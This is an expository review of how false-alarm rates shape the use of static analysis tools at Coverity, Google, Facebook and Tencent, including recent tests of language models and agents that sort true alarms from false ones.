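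Larger surveys give similar results. Umann and Porkoláb review a survey of 375 respondents at Microsoft in *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* False alarms ranked third among the difficulties, behind unwanted checks that were on by default and bad warning messages. Missing too many errors ranked second to last, which supports Coverity's decision to accept more misses. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) reviewed 89 papers on security analyzers in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* and found that over two-thirds mentioned false alarms as a problem. Poor output came next, with little more than half as many mentions.

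People who use these tools for security may have different priorities. Umann and Porkoláb also describe a 2024 survey with 175 responses from users of security analyzers. Those who had changed the settings switched checks on more often than they switched them off, which suggests that they would rather have extra false alarms than miss a vulnerability. This evidence is indirect, and 54% of the respondents had not changed the settings.

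### Five open-source projects

Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, studied what developers did with 39,495 Coverity alerts in five large open-source projects over several years. They counted an alert as fixed if someone had changed the affected file between the last scan that showed the alert and the first that did not, unless the developer had deleted the file or suppressed the alert. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the alert. When they checked 125 apparent fixes manually, they could confirm 91.

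Developers could also label an alert as a bug, as false, or as intentional, meaning the alert was correct but the code was deliberate. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, counts only alerts with one of these three labels.

| Project | Alerts | Fixed | Marked false, out of all alerts | Marked false, out of labelled alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 17,133 | 36.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
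| Firefox | 12,945 | 48.4% | 7.4% | 32% |
| Samba | 4,186 | 27.4% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Kodi | 2,325 | 49.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| oVirt-engine | 2,906 | 31.3% | 44.0% | 82% |

The second-to-last column probably understates the true false-alarm share, because it treats every unlabelled alert as correct. The last column probably overstates it, because developers often fixed a bug without labelling it. For Linux, Firefox and Samba, the two figures fall on opposite sides of 30%, so the data cannot show whether these projects were above Coverity's limit.

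The oVirt-engine project, which makes software for managing virtual machines, was above 30% on either count. Its developers nevertheless ran 790 analyses in less than six years, told the researchers that they always labelled the alerts, and fixed almost a third of them. They may have been able to dismiss many false alarms quickly because they had learned which kinds of alert were usually wrong. Two kinds made up 41% of all alerts, and the developers fixed only 10.9% of one and 1.6% of the other.

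The median fix rate of the five projects was 36.7%, which Imtiaz and colleagues consider far from ideal. It is also well below what Google's 10% limit on unhelpful reports would require. But many of the unfixed alerts may have been correct. About a quarter of the Linux alerts were still open when the study ended, and the median time to fix an alert ranged from 36 days in Kodi to 245 in Linux. Fixes typically changed only two to seven lines in the affected file.

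Imtiaz and colleagues selected projects that had used Coverity for at least five years and whose developers still monitored the alerts. This excluded any project that had switched the tool off after too many false alarms. Developers can evidently tolerate a false-alarm share above 30%, as those at oVirt-engine did, but we cannot tell from the study how many others gave up.

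## Google: different limits for warnings and for blocks

Coverity aimed for less than 20% false alarms in all its stable checkers, but Google has two limits, because some of its checks stop programmers from working and others only comment on their code. Google had earlier tried several analyzers, including Coverity's, but its programmers largely stopped using them. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) blame false alarms, the size of Google's codebase and a poor fit with the way programmers worked. The best-documented failure involved FindBugs, a free Java bug finder that also came up in Johnson and colleagues' interviews.

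### Three attempts to introduce FindBugs

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), by Google engineers, describes three attempts to introduce static analysis at the company. In the first, in 2006, a small team began running FindBugs every night over all of Google's Java code and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the list because they had no other reason to visit the dashboard and couldn't easily tell new problems from old ones.

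The team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the 9,473 warnings FindBugs had raised and reviewed 3,954 of them. They filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of those reviewed) but fixed only 640 (16%), so at least 1,106 reported problems stayed in the code.

False alarms cannot explain most of that gap, since an engineer had looked at each of these warnings and filed a report anyway. According to the engineers, many of the bugs were real but too unimportant to fix. The code was already in use, and testing and review had probably caught most of the errors that caused visible trouble. Changing working code also carries a risk. A 2020 book chapter from Google gives the example of a warning that a program never calls some piece of code. A programmer might respond by adding a call, which would cause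 untested code to run. Google could also correct a faulty service quickly and cheaply, so leaving a doubtful bug alone was less risky for Google than for Airbus.

A later survey at Google found that problems seemed more serious to developers when they were caught at compile time. Google asked some developers about errors that had just stopped their code from compiling, and others about fixes they had received for the same problems in existing code. Developers considered 74% of the issues caught at compile time real problems and 6% critical, compared with 21% and none for those in existing code.

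In the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever a programmer sent a change to a colleague for review, and its warnings appeared as comments on the change. The timing was better, but developers lost confidence because too many comments gave them no reason to act. Each developer could also hide warnings from their own view, so members of a team saw different lists. One developer could clean up a problem while another, who had hidden the warning, kept adding new instances. Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its code-review tool. In 2014 only 35 of its developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

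### Counting what developers do

After these failures, Google's engineers began to measure what they call effective false positives, which are reports on which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the report is correct. For example, one Java check flags a call that tests whether a table contains a certain value, in case the programmer meant to test for a key. Sometimes the programmer did mean the value, so the report is wrong, but it does not count as an effective false positive if the programmer then switches to a method with a clearer name.

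A correct warning can count as a false alarm if programmers misunderstand it. In 2014 Google introduced a check for a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. When programmers used other placeholders, the check warned that they had supplied too many arguments. About once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong because the numbers of placeholders and arguments matched, but the warning was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only %s.

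Coverity's staff had run into the same kind of disagreement and learned not to argue. Google's measure counts a misunderstood warning against the analyzer, which gives the analyzer's author a reason to improve the message. Sadowski and colleagues found that 75% of the complaints about one analyzer came from misread wording.

Google also had a practical reason to measure whether engineers acted on warnings. Its managers usually don't require engineers to use static analysis, and the people who build the tools have to justify their work with data. A long list of correct warnings is poor evidence of a tool's value if nobody acts on them, as the 2009 review week showed.

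The drawback is that the developer's judgement becomes final. A dismissed warning about a serious security flaw counts as an effective false positive, just as a dismissed nonsensical warning does. Google allows for this in a footnote, noting that reviewers might accept a much higher rate of effective false positives from security analyses that identify critical problems. Google's security teams can also search the whole codebase for such problems without showing the results to everyone else.

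### Zero for checks that stop the build

A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can respond to a suspicious line by printing a warning and continuing, or by reporting an error and stopping. Google found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so for its main languages it either makes a check an error or leaves it out of the compiler.

For Java, these checks are part of a tool called Error Prone. An error stops everybody whose code triggers it, including people whose code is correct, so such a check must produce no effective false positives, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. The problem it reports must also be easy to understand and fix, and must concern correctness rather than style.

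The first check that Google introduced this way is typical. It detects reversed arguments in calls to checkNotNull. Java programmers at Google can write checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null") to stop a program if uid is missing. If they reverse the two arguments, which hardly anyone would do on purpose, the function tests the message instead of uid. The message is never missing, so the test always passes, even when uid is missing.

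Before turning on a new error, the Error Prone team runs the check over the entire codebase, generates a fix for each existing case and sends the fixes to the teams that own the code. This prevents the new error from breaking programs that already work. It also tests the check thoroughly. Google's codebase had about two billion lines by 2018, so a check that wrongly flags ordinary code will probably do so somewhere in it. Of the developers who received such fixes and answered a survey, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

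Airbus reached zero false alarms by making a sound analyzer more precise, whereas Google does so by choosing checks that are almost always right. The current version of Error Prone's *Criteria for new checks* describes the checks as "intentionally neither 100% sound nor 100% complete". If only strange code that nobody writes in practice would trigger a false alarm, Google counts the rate as zero. The maintainers give priority to false alarms that break builds on ordinary code, and usually set aside complaints about code that no one is likely to write. They receive a growing number of these complaints from people using AI to generate odd variants of the test cases.

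Letting only checks with no false alarms block code is easy, but Google's engineers acknowledge that many serious problems do not qualify for a block, either because no check can always detect them correctly or because fixing them requires too much restructuring.

### Up to 10% for comments in code review

Problems that do not qualify for the compiler can still appear in code review. Since July 2013, a platform called Tricorder has run many analyzers on each proposed change and posted their results as comments. An analyzer may produce up to 10% effective false positives at this stage, because the developer can ignore a bad comment. Developers also expect criticism during review and often have to wait for a reviewer anyway. The reviewer sees the comments too, so a developer who ignores a good one may have to explain why.

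| Where the result appears | Effect on the developer | Limit on effective false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Stops the build | None allowed |
| Code review | Adds a comment that the author can ignore | 10% |

Individual teams can also make a check block their own changes. They usually ask for this when they have written a very specific check that raises no false alarms, so blocking checks again have a stricter limit on false alarms than checks that only warn.

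Google enforces the 10% limit by counting clicks. Authors and reviewers can click "Not useful" on a comment, and reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it. If the analyzer suggests a correction, the author can click "Apply fix". Sadowski and colleagues define an analyzer's not-useful rate as

Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix).

In 2015, an analyzer with a rate of 10% went on probation, and its author had to show progress. If the rate was above 25%, the Tricorder team might turn the analyzer off at once. The 2018 article describes a stricter rule, under which the team disables any analyzer above 10% until its author has improved it. The team has done this several times, usually while the author removed a few very noisy checks, but it has rarely had to disable an analyzer permanently. Enforcement could be slow. An analyzer for documentation in Java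 code was already on probation when a new bug sharply raised its rate in week 24 of 2014, and the fix came out in week 33.

Tricorder at first let each user hide results, as the FindBugs comments had. When the team removed these settings, users immediately began to complain. The team learned from these complaints that the C++ style checker had also been running on files in another language, Objective-C, whose programmers had hidden its results. The team also disabled the HTML checker because it was so rarely right. Hiding results had spared users some annoyance, but it had kept the people who could fix the checkers from learning about their faults.

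By January 2018, Tricorder's analyzers were receiving more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks from reviewers and about 250 "Not useful" clicks each day, and code authors were applying about 3,000 suggested fixes a day. The 2015 formula gives a not-useful rate of about 3%. The 2018 article compares only "Not useful" with "Please fix" clicks, which gives slightly under 5%. Google also puts Tricorder's overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%.

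The click rate, however, does not match the definition of an effective false positive. If a developer ignores a comment without clicking anything, the comment is an effective false positive because the developer took no positive action, but the formula does not count it. On an average day in the 2015 data, Tricorder produced 93,000 results and received 716 "Please fix" and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the results concerned lines that the author had not changed. Tricorder usually hides such results, and Google could not tell how many of the others developers had read. The formula also misses some useful results, because developers often fix a problem before the reviewer can click "Please fix".

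*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the difference between counting clicks and counting fixes. The researchers built AutoCommenter, a language model that comments on breaches of Google's coding guidelines. About 10% of its comments in code review received a feedback click, and over 80% of those comments were rated favourably. By comparing the first and final versions of the code, the researchers estimated that developers had resolved about 40% of all the comments, so about 60% were effective false positives by the definition. An analyzer would stay within a 10% limit on effective false positives only if developers fixed at least 90% of the problems it reported.

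### Where the 10% came from

According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the paper's first author, Caitlin Sadowski, initially chose the 10% cutoff "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

It is doubtful that Google's limit matches those of other companies. Sadowski and colleagues name Coverity as an example and cite its report on open-source code for 2012. Coverity announced a false-alarm share of 9.7% for that year, but the limit it had set itself was twice as high. Coverity also divided by all reports, while Google divides only by those that somebody clicked on.

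The evidence on developers' satisfaction is better, though indirect. Tricorder had about 30 analyzers in 2015 and 146 by January 2018, and developers kept asking for more. Google's earlier attempts had failed, so something about Tricorder worked, but it may not have been the 10% limit. Tricorder also avoided the dashboard, concentrated on newly changed code, offered ready-made fixes and gave every member of a team the same view. Google has not published a comparison of different limits that would separate the effect of the 10% limit from the effects of these changes. Most analyzers were also well below the limit. The overall rate was around 5% in late 2014, and the most successful analyzers had rates of 0 to 3%, so Tricorder's record is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a rate of 15%.

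AutoCommenter comes closer to a test, because its team aimed for 80% favourable clicks and so accepted up to 20% unfavourable ones. In early use by about 3,000 volunteers, 54% of clicks were favourable. Fifteen developers from other teams then rated a sample of comments and found that some were correct but hardly worth acting on, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. The AutoCommenter team suppressed comments that were based on any of 22 guidelines, rewrote the summaries of other guidelines and reached its target.

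In July 2023 Vijayvergiya and colleagues gave AutoCommenter to a randomly chosen half of Google's developers. They found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them or how many rounds of comments they needed. The experiment therefore detected no harm from a rate of unfavourable clicks near 20%. But the other half had no AutoCommenter, and the experiment did not measure trust, so it could have missed a slow loss of patience like the one Coverity described.

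Outside Google, *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) estimates that very roughly 20% of reports from serious tools are false alarms, and that correct reports of little interest usually outnumber the false ones. Such tools would be far over Google's limit, by Google's definition. Static analysis is still much more efficient than other ways of finding bugs, according to the article, because people who know the code can quickly dismiss an irrelevant report.

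The 10% limit was the Tricorder team's own rule, and the team disabled the analyzers that exceeded it. Some later literature treats the figure as a discovery about human behaviour. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, states that Google's developers routinely dismissed or disabled analyzers with rates above approximately 10%, but the Tricorder paper reports no such finding.

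### The limit in 2026

The rule still applies, at least loosely. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues write in *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) that a tool must stay below 10% "as a general guideline" to keep posting in code review. They compare 370 tools that had each posted at least 100 results. The formula has changed slightly. The unfavourable button is now "Not helpful", and the total includes clicks on "Helpful" instead of "Apply fix".

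Google's Auto-Diagnose uses a language model to read the logs of failed tests and explain what went wrong. Google began running it across the company in May 2025. Of the 517 clicks it received as feedback, 436 were "Please fix", 51 were "Helpful" and 30 were "Not helpful", so the "Not helpful" rate was 5.8%.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers, who made all the "Please fix" clicks. The developers who wrote the changes, and who had to use the diagnoses, made 81 clicks, of which 30 (37%) were unfavourable. Auto-Diagnose still ranked 14th of the 370 tools by this count. Ziftci and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to report a bad experience than a good one, which is plausible because three experts judged 90% of the 71 diagnoses they examined to be accurate. Whether a tool passes can also depend on which clicks are included.

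The median tool received feedback clicks on only 0.12% of its results, or about 12 for every 10,000 results. Two "Not helpful" clicks out of 12 would put a tool over the 10% limit. Google can therefore use the limit to decide which tools to look into, but for many tools the "Not helpful" rate is too noisy to serve as a measurement.

In March 2026 Linux developers began to argue about how much weight to give an AI reviewer's comments. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, had just announced Sashiko, a system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel using computing paid for by Google. It found 53% of a set of 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed. Gushchin had no figure for false alarms, which are "much harder" to measure, but thought Sashiko was rarely completely wrong and sometimes raised too many minor issues.

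Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, then proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. According to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs, and Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If every review contained three comments, and 60% of reviews contained exactly one correct comment and the rest contained none, then 80% of the comments would be wrong. Patch authors can skip bad comments while responding is optional, but under Morton's proposal they would have to answer every one.

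## Facebook: the same false alarms, ignored or acted on

Facebook ran the same analyzer, Infer, in two ways. Developers ignored almost every report from the first and fixed most of those from the second, although the Infer team believed the share of false alarms was the same in both. This comparison comes closer than Google's record to separating the effect of false alarms from that of timing.

### Infer overnight and in code review

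Facebook acquired Infer in 2013 when it bought Monoidics, the startup that developed it. Infer first checked for errors that cause many crashes, namely null pointers and failures to release memory and other resources. Facebook could fix its website the same day, but a fix to a phone app helped only people who installed the new version, so errors in the apps were worth catching early.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes the two deployments. At first, Infer ran every night on the Android app's entire codebase. The team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. It had worked hard to reduce false alarms to, by its own estimate, less than 20% of reports, the same level that Coverity aimed for. Developers nevertheless fixed almost none of the issues. If that estimate was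 right, about 16 of every 20 reports they ignored were real errors.

The team then ran Infer on each change a developer submitted for review. Infer posted its reports as comments on the relevant lines and normally reported only errors the change had introduced. The fix rate rose above 70%. O'Hearn (2023), a co-founder of Monoidics, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*. When Facebook open-sourced Infer in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at around 80%.

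The contrast surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two reasons for it. First, switching context takes effort. A developer who receives a report about other code has to put the current problem aside and recall how that code works, but during review the developer is already discussing the code in question. Second, it can be hard to tell from an overnight list who should fix an error, because the person who caused it may have left the company and a developer who knows the code may no longer work on it. A comment on a change usually reaches the person who has just introduced the problem.

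Infer had to be quick for this to work, because a comment that arrives after an hour may come too late. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues) reports that a full analysis could take more than four hours. Infer therefore stores a summary of what each function needs to run safely and what it leaves in memory. When a change comes in, Infer analyses only the changed functions and those that depend on them, and uses the stored summaries for the rest. Facebook kept the nightly run to prepare the summaries.

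### Other differences between the two deployments

A low false-alarm share was not enough to make developers act. The overnight trial was small, but chance cannot explain the gap. If each report had a 70% chance of being fixed, independently of the others, the probability of two or fewer fixes among 20 reports would be less than one in a million.

But more than the timing changed, so this was not a controlled experiment. The overnight reports concerned code already in the app, and Google's developers had also taken problems in existing code less seriously. O'Hearn notes in *Formal Reasoning* that the review-time run was meant to catch errors in new changes. The overnight reports also came as an assignment from another team, whereas the review-time reports were comments on a change that a reviewer could see.

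Both explanations come from what developers told the Infer team, so we cannot say how much each contributed. Calcagno and colleagues attribute the poor overnight results to context switching "amongst other reasons", which they do not list.

We also don't know whether the false-alarm share stayed the same, because the 20% was an estimate and new code may produce a different mix of reports from old code. If developers fixed only real errors, a 70% fix rate means at most 30% of the review-time reports were false. Facebook did not try different false-alarm shares in code review, so the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms its developers would have accepted there.

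### Zoncolan: sending doubtful reports to experts

Facebook built a second analyzer, Zoncolan, to find security flaws in its web code, which had more than 100 million lines. Zoncolan follows data from places where an attacker can supply it to places where it could do damage. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) gives the example of a form for adding someone to a group. The site's code built the form's web address by attaching a username to the end. An attacker could supply "../../users/delete_user/" as the username, and anyone who then submitted the form would delete a user's account.

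Facebook routes Zoncolan's reports differently depending on how reliable each kind of report has proved. The shares in the table cover more than 1,100 issues from 2018 that were serious enough to need immediate action.

| Who receives the report | When | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the change, directly | Usually before the change enters the codebase | 46% |
| The security engineer on call | Before the change enters the codebase | 33% |
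| Other security engineers | Usually afterwards | 21% |

Security engineers first review every alarm a new rule raises in the existing code. They explain each false alarm to Zoncolan's developers, who then refine the analysis. By 2019 about a third of the categories had become precise enough to run on new changes, and Zoncolan posted comments without an expert's involvement only for those with very few false alarms. For the others, the engineer on call checks the alarm and can then block the change. Because a person confirms the problem first, Facebook can block changes using less reliable checks than Google, which allows a check to stop the build only if it raises no false alarms. Companies that run AI filters can likewise escalate flagged conversations to a person for confirmation.

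Distefano and colleagues report that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. That percentage can only include bugs that somebody found. They give the "action rate", the share of reports that led to action, as "above 80%" in one place and "close to 80%" in another.

Over more than two years, Facebook counted only about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. A bug counts as a miss only if it belongs to a category that Zoncolan checks for, so this low count is consistent with Zoncolan finding only 43.3% of severe bugs. In one six-month period, Zoncolan's reports led to fixes for 333 severe bugs, 211 of them in new changes. If the 43.3% refers to the same period, other methods found roughly 440 more, nearly all of which must have been in categories that Zoncolan did not cover.

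### Tolerance depends on severity and audience

According to Distefano and colleagues, Facebook tolerates fewer missed bugs as the possible harm rises. It tolerates fewer missed crashes in a phone app than missed style violations. For problems that could affect security or privacy, they write, "our tolerance for false positives is higher still". They present this as the company's policy and do not measure how developers' patience varies with severity.

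Facebook followed this policy with Pysa, a tool for Python code that uses the same algorithms as Zoncolan. According to Facebook's *Pysa*, the tool raised 330 issues in proposed changes, of which 150 (45%) were false alarms. Another 49 were significant, and 131 were real but less severe because of mitigating circumstances. The false-alarm share was well above the 30% at which Coverity saw problems, yet Facebook was happy with the trade-off. Pysa's main users are security engineers, whose job includes investigating such reports. The most serious reports therefore also go to the most patient readers, and Facebook's figures can't show how much severity and patience each contribute to the tolerance for false alarms.

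The time it takes to dismiss a false alarm matters too. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Facebook's parent company in which language models write tests meant to fail on risky code changes. After other models and fixed rules had sorted the failures, the researchers sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a change in the program's behaviour was intended. Only eight of the messages (19.5%) revealed a real bug, but four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. At five minutes each, the other 33 messages would have taken less than three hours in total, whereas even a simple Astrée alarm could take days to classify.

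This does not show that programmers would keep putting up with alarms if 80% of them were false. The 41 messages went out over about six weeks, so few engineers could have received enough to lose patience as Coverity described.

### Counting actions instead of errors

Facebook's analysis teams pay more attention to the reports people act on and the misses they happen to observe than to true error rates. To know how many bugs a tool misses, they would have to know about every bug nobody has found. The false-alarm share is also hard to measure, because someone would have to judge every report while developers made thousands of changes a day. Pysa's 330 reports were few enough to classify. But Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) found in *RacerD*, their paper on Facebook's race detector, that the programmer and the reviewer could not always tell whether a report was true, even after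 hours of work. They call the false-alarm share in a large deployment "un-knowable" for practical purposes.

In code review, a report counts as acted on if the developer revises the change so that the report disappears. For a security problem in existing code, the action may be an expert filing a task for the team responsible. Facebook learns of missed bugs from crash logs, security reviews and outside researchers' reports. O'Hearn (2016) had already argued for measuring an analyzer's value by its fix rate instead of the more traditional measure, false alarms.

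A low fix rate does not always mean many false alarms. One Facebook check finds places where a C++ program stores a value and never uses it. Apart from faults in the check itself, it raises no false alarms, but developers fixed only 70% of its reports before committing the change. Some fixed the problem in a later change. In other cases, a developer had renamed a file and the check reported an old problem as new. If only immediate fixes counted, this check would exceed Google's 10% limit on effective false positives. Its fix rate also suggests that Infer's 70% in code review was about as high as the team could have hoped for.

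Observed misses can greatly understate the real number. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tests three releases of Infer on C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities, and on versions in which developers had fixed them. The most accurate release found 1,003 of the vulnerable cases and missed 8,820. It also flagged 505 of the fixed cases, which counted as false alarms even if Infer had found some other real defect. The newest release did worse, with 830 found and 872 false alarms. Many of the vulnerabilities may have been of kinds that Infer was not designed to find, so the test does not contradict Facebook's favourable experience, but developers may be satisfied with a tool that misses most of the defects in their code.

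### RacerD: a guarantee about the reports

In 2016 researchers at Facebook began work on an analyzer that would prove programs free of data races. A data race occurs when two unsynchronized threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. Later that year, engineers who were about to split the work of the Android News Feed among several threads asked for help. They could not wait years for a proof, so the researchers built RacerD, a bug finder in Infer.

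RacerD summarises which variables each method (a function belonging to a class) reads or writes, whether it holds a lock at the time, and what is known about the thread it runs on. It then compares the summaries. If one method writes a counter while holding a lock and another reads the counter without taking the lock, the lock doesn't stop them from accessing it at the same time, so RacerD reports a race. Comparing summaries avoids trying every order in which the threads could run, which would take more than 3.4 million years for two threads of 40 instructions each, even at a billion orders per second.

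Developers fixed over 2,500 of RacerD's reports in the year to March 2018. The fix rate was about 50%, lower than Infer's 70%, but developers said they valued the reports because races are hard to debug. Races are also hard to explain, as Coverity had found, so RacerD lists the calls leading to each conflicting access and hides near-duplicates.

Blackshear and colleagues guess that about 20% of RacerD's reports were false. They subtract the 30% of reports that developers left unfixed even for the check with no false alarms from the 50% left unfixed for RacerD. This is slightly wrong because the 30% applies only to true reports. If developers fixed 70% of the true reports and none of the false ones, a 50% fix rate would mean that 50/70, or about 71%, of the reports were true and 29% were false. The false share may be lower than 29%, since races often have causes in another team's code, so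 developers may leave more of the true reports unfixed. A sample of ignored reports also suggested around 20%.

The researchers knew of only three races that RacerD had missed in Facebook's apps, all because of programming mistakes in the tool. Somebody reported a fourth, but RacerD had warned about it and the developer had misunderstood the warning.

They also tried to bring RacerD closer to soundness, the guarantee that a tool misses no race. One attempt tracked objects that become visible outside the method that created them, and another tracked different names for the same memory. Both raised too many false alarms to be put into use. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, therefore looked for a different guarantee. Their True Positives Theorem guarantees that, under certain assumptions, every race the tool reports can happen.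 This is useful only if the tool still finds many races.

The most important assumption is that a program can take either branch at every "if". Suppose one method writes a variable only when a setting is on, another reads it only when the setting is off, and the setting never changes. The two methods can never race, but the theorem assumes both branches are possible, so a report of a race between them counts as true. Facebook's Android engineers had told the researchers that most of their code did not rely on such conditions to prevent races.

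Gorogiannis and colleagues proved the theorem for RacerDX, a stricter version of RacerD. Even with these assumptions, it does not hold for RacerD itself. To ensure that two methods reach the same memory, RacerDX discards some possible races, such as one on x.f.g when either method also reads or writes x.f. Writing x.f may make x.f.g refer to different memory, but reading it often changes nothing, so the rule also discards real races. On five open-source Java projects, RacerDX made between 10% and 57% fewer reports than RacerD. The researchers examined a sample of the missing reports, and every one was a real race.

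## Tencent: language models that sort true alarms from false

Facebook's RacerDX discards some real races to make its reports reliable. Several research groups have tried a similar tradeoff with language models. An analyzer reports everything it suspects, and a model reads each alarm and discards those it judges false. Du, Feng and colleagues tested this at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026).

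Tencent's own analyzer, BkCheck, scans every change to the code. It favours false alarms over missed bugs, but Du and colleagues do not show that it is sound. Tencent's programmers can't ignore its reports the way Facebook's ignored the overnight ones. A developer has to check every alarm, and a second reviewer rechecks each one the developer calls false. In interviews, five employees said a check takes about ten minutes on average, so a false alarm can take about 20 minutes of work.

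The researchers collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, all about null pointers, out-of-bounds array accesses or division by zero. Reviewers had found 328 of them (76%) false and 105 true. The researchers had left out many other false alarms because some of the code was missing, and they put the false share above 90% with those included. They also left out alarms that reviewers could not settle, which probably made the rest easier to sort.

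### What the models removed and what they lost

The simplest technique was to show a model the alarm and the code and ask whether the alarm was true. Depending on the model, this removed 26 to 52% of the false alarms but also 16 to 38% of the true ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples or describing the type of bug changed these percentages, but two techniques that combined a model with static analysis did best. One of them, LLM4SA, gives the model the functions that call the suspicious code and the functions that code calls.

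The other, LLM4PFA, collects the conditions that must hold for the error to occur, and the model judges whether they can all hold at once. Suppose a program divides by n only after checking that n is greater than zero. Division by zero would require n to be both zero and positive, so an alarm for that error is false. The table shows LLM4PFA's results with four models, using counts calculated from the study's rounded rates.

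| Model | False alarms removed (of 328) | True alarms lost (of 105) | False-alarm share afterwards | Cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 322 (98%) | 26 (25%) | 7% | $0.020, 13 seconds |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 322 (98%) | 22 (21%) | 7% | $0.0056, 16 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 311 (95%) | 15 (14%) | 16% | $0.0025, 58 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4 | 309 (94%) | 13 (12%) | 17% | $0.12, 17 seconds |

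All four results meet Coverity's 20% target, and two are below Google's 10%, although Google also counts correct reports that developers ignore. But if 90% of the original alarms were false and the models sorted them equally well, false alarms would make up 17 to 37% of those that remained. For the two models that lost the fewest bugs, the share would exceed the 30% at which Coverity saw problems.

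Even the most expensive model would have sorted all 433 alarms for about $52, whereas the developers' first round of checks would take about 72 hours. The main drawback is that the models discard some real bugs. Du and colleagues say that companies expect a sorter to keep at least 90% of true alarms, but LLM4PFA kept 75 to 88%. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, but they removed only about a quarter of the false alarms, and more than 70% of the remaining alarms were false.

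Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, doesn't show how many real bugs a classifier dismisses. LineVul, an older classifier that the researchers also tried, labeled every alarm false. Its accuracy was 76%, even though it dismissed all 105 real bugs.

### Why fallible sorting breaks the guarantee

If a fallible model sorts a sound analyzer's alarms, an empty list no longer proves that the program is free of the errors the analyzer checks for, because the model may have discarded a real one. The combined system is unsound even if the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a program has ten real errors and the model keeps each true alarm with 88% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all ten is about 28%. A two-stage AI filter has the same weakness if its second classifier can release what the first one flagged.

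BkCheck had no proven guarantee for lost true alarms to break, but the same losses would have denied Airbus the proof it wanted from Astrée. Newer models and better prompts can reduce these losses. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on alarms from the security analyzer CodeQL, giving them the path of the suspicious data and a checklist for the type of flaw. On 58 alarms from seven open-source projects, GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and none of the 23 true ones. The smaller gpt-oss-20b removed 33 false alarms but also 5 true ones. (These counts treat the paper's "recall" as the share of false alarms removed, because its figures don't fit the data otherwise.) GPT-5's result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that loses one true alarm in ten on average would still have about a 9% chance of keeping all 23.

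Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, ran a larger test using coding agents, which can open other files and run commands before classifying an alarm. On a benchmark of small Java programs, the agent that removed the most false alarms reduced the share of harmless programs flagged from 98% to 6%, but it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%). It dismissed about 1% of SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query, and 77% of weak cryptography vulnerabilities.

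The choice of model made a large difference too. On 50 alarms from real Java projects, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5 identified 93% of the false alarms but also dismissed two-thirds of the true ones. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed no true alarms but identified only 39% of the false ones. Another agent did much better on 50 alarms from recent C and C++ code. It removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 true ones. Xiong and Zhang nevertheless advise against letting agents suppress alarms automatically.

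The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) repairs the code if it classifies a warning as true. If it classifies the warning as false, it can add a comment that turns off all the analyzer's warnings on that line, so one misclassification could also hide other errors there.

### Sorting without losing true alarms

A model can help without discarding any alarms, for example by ranking or explaining them. The analyzer's guarantee then still holds if people read the whole list. At Tencent, the models' explanations cut the average time to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three. For 433 alarms, that would reduce the first round from 72 hours to 22. Du and colleagues found that even partly wrong explanations saved time, but they do not report how often such an explanation led a reviewer to dismiss a real bug.

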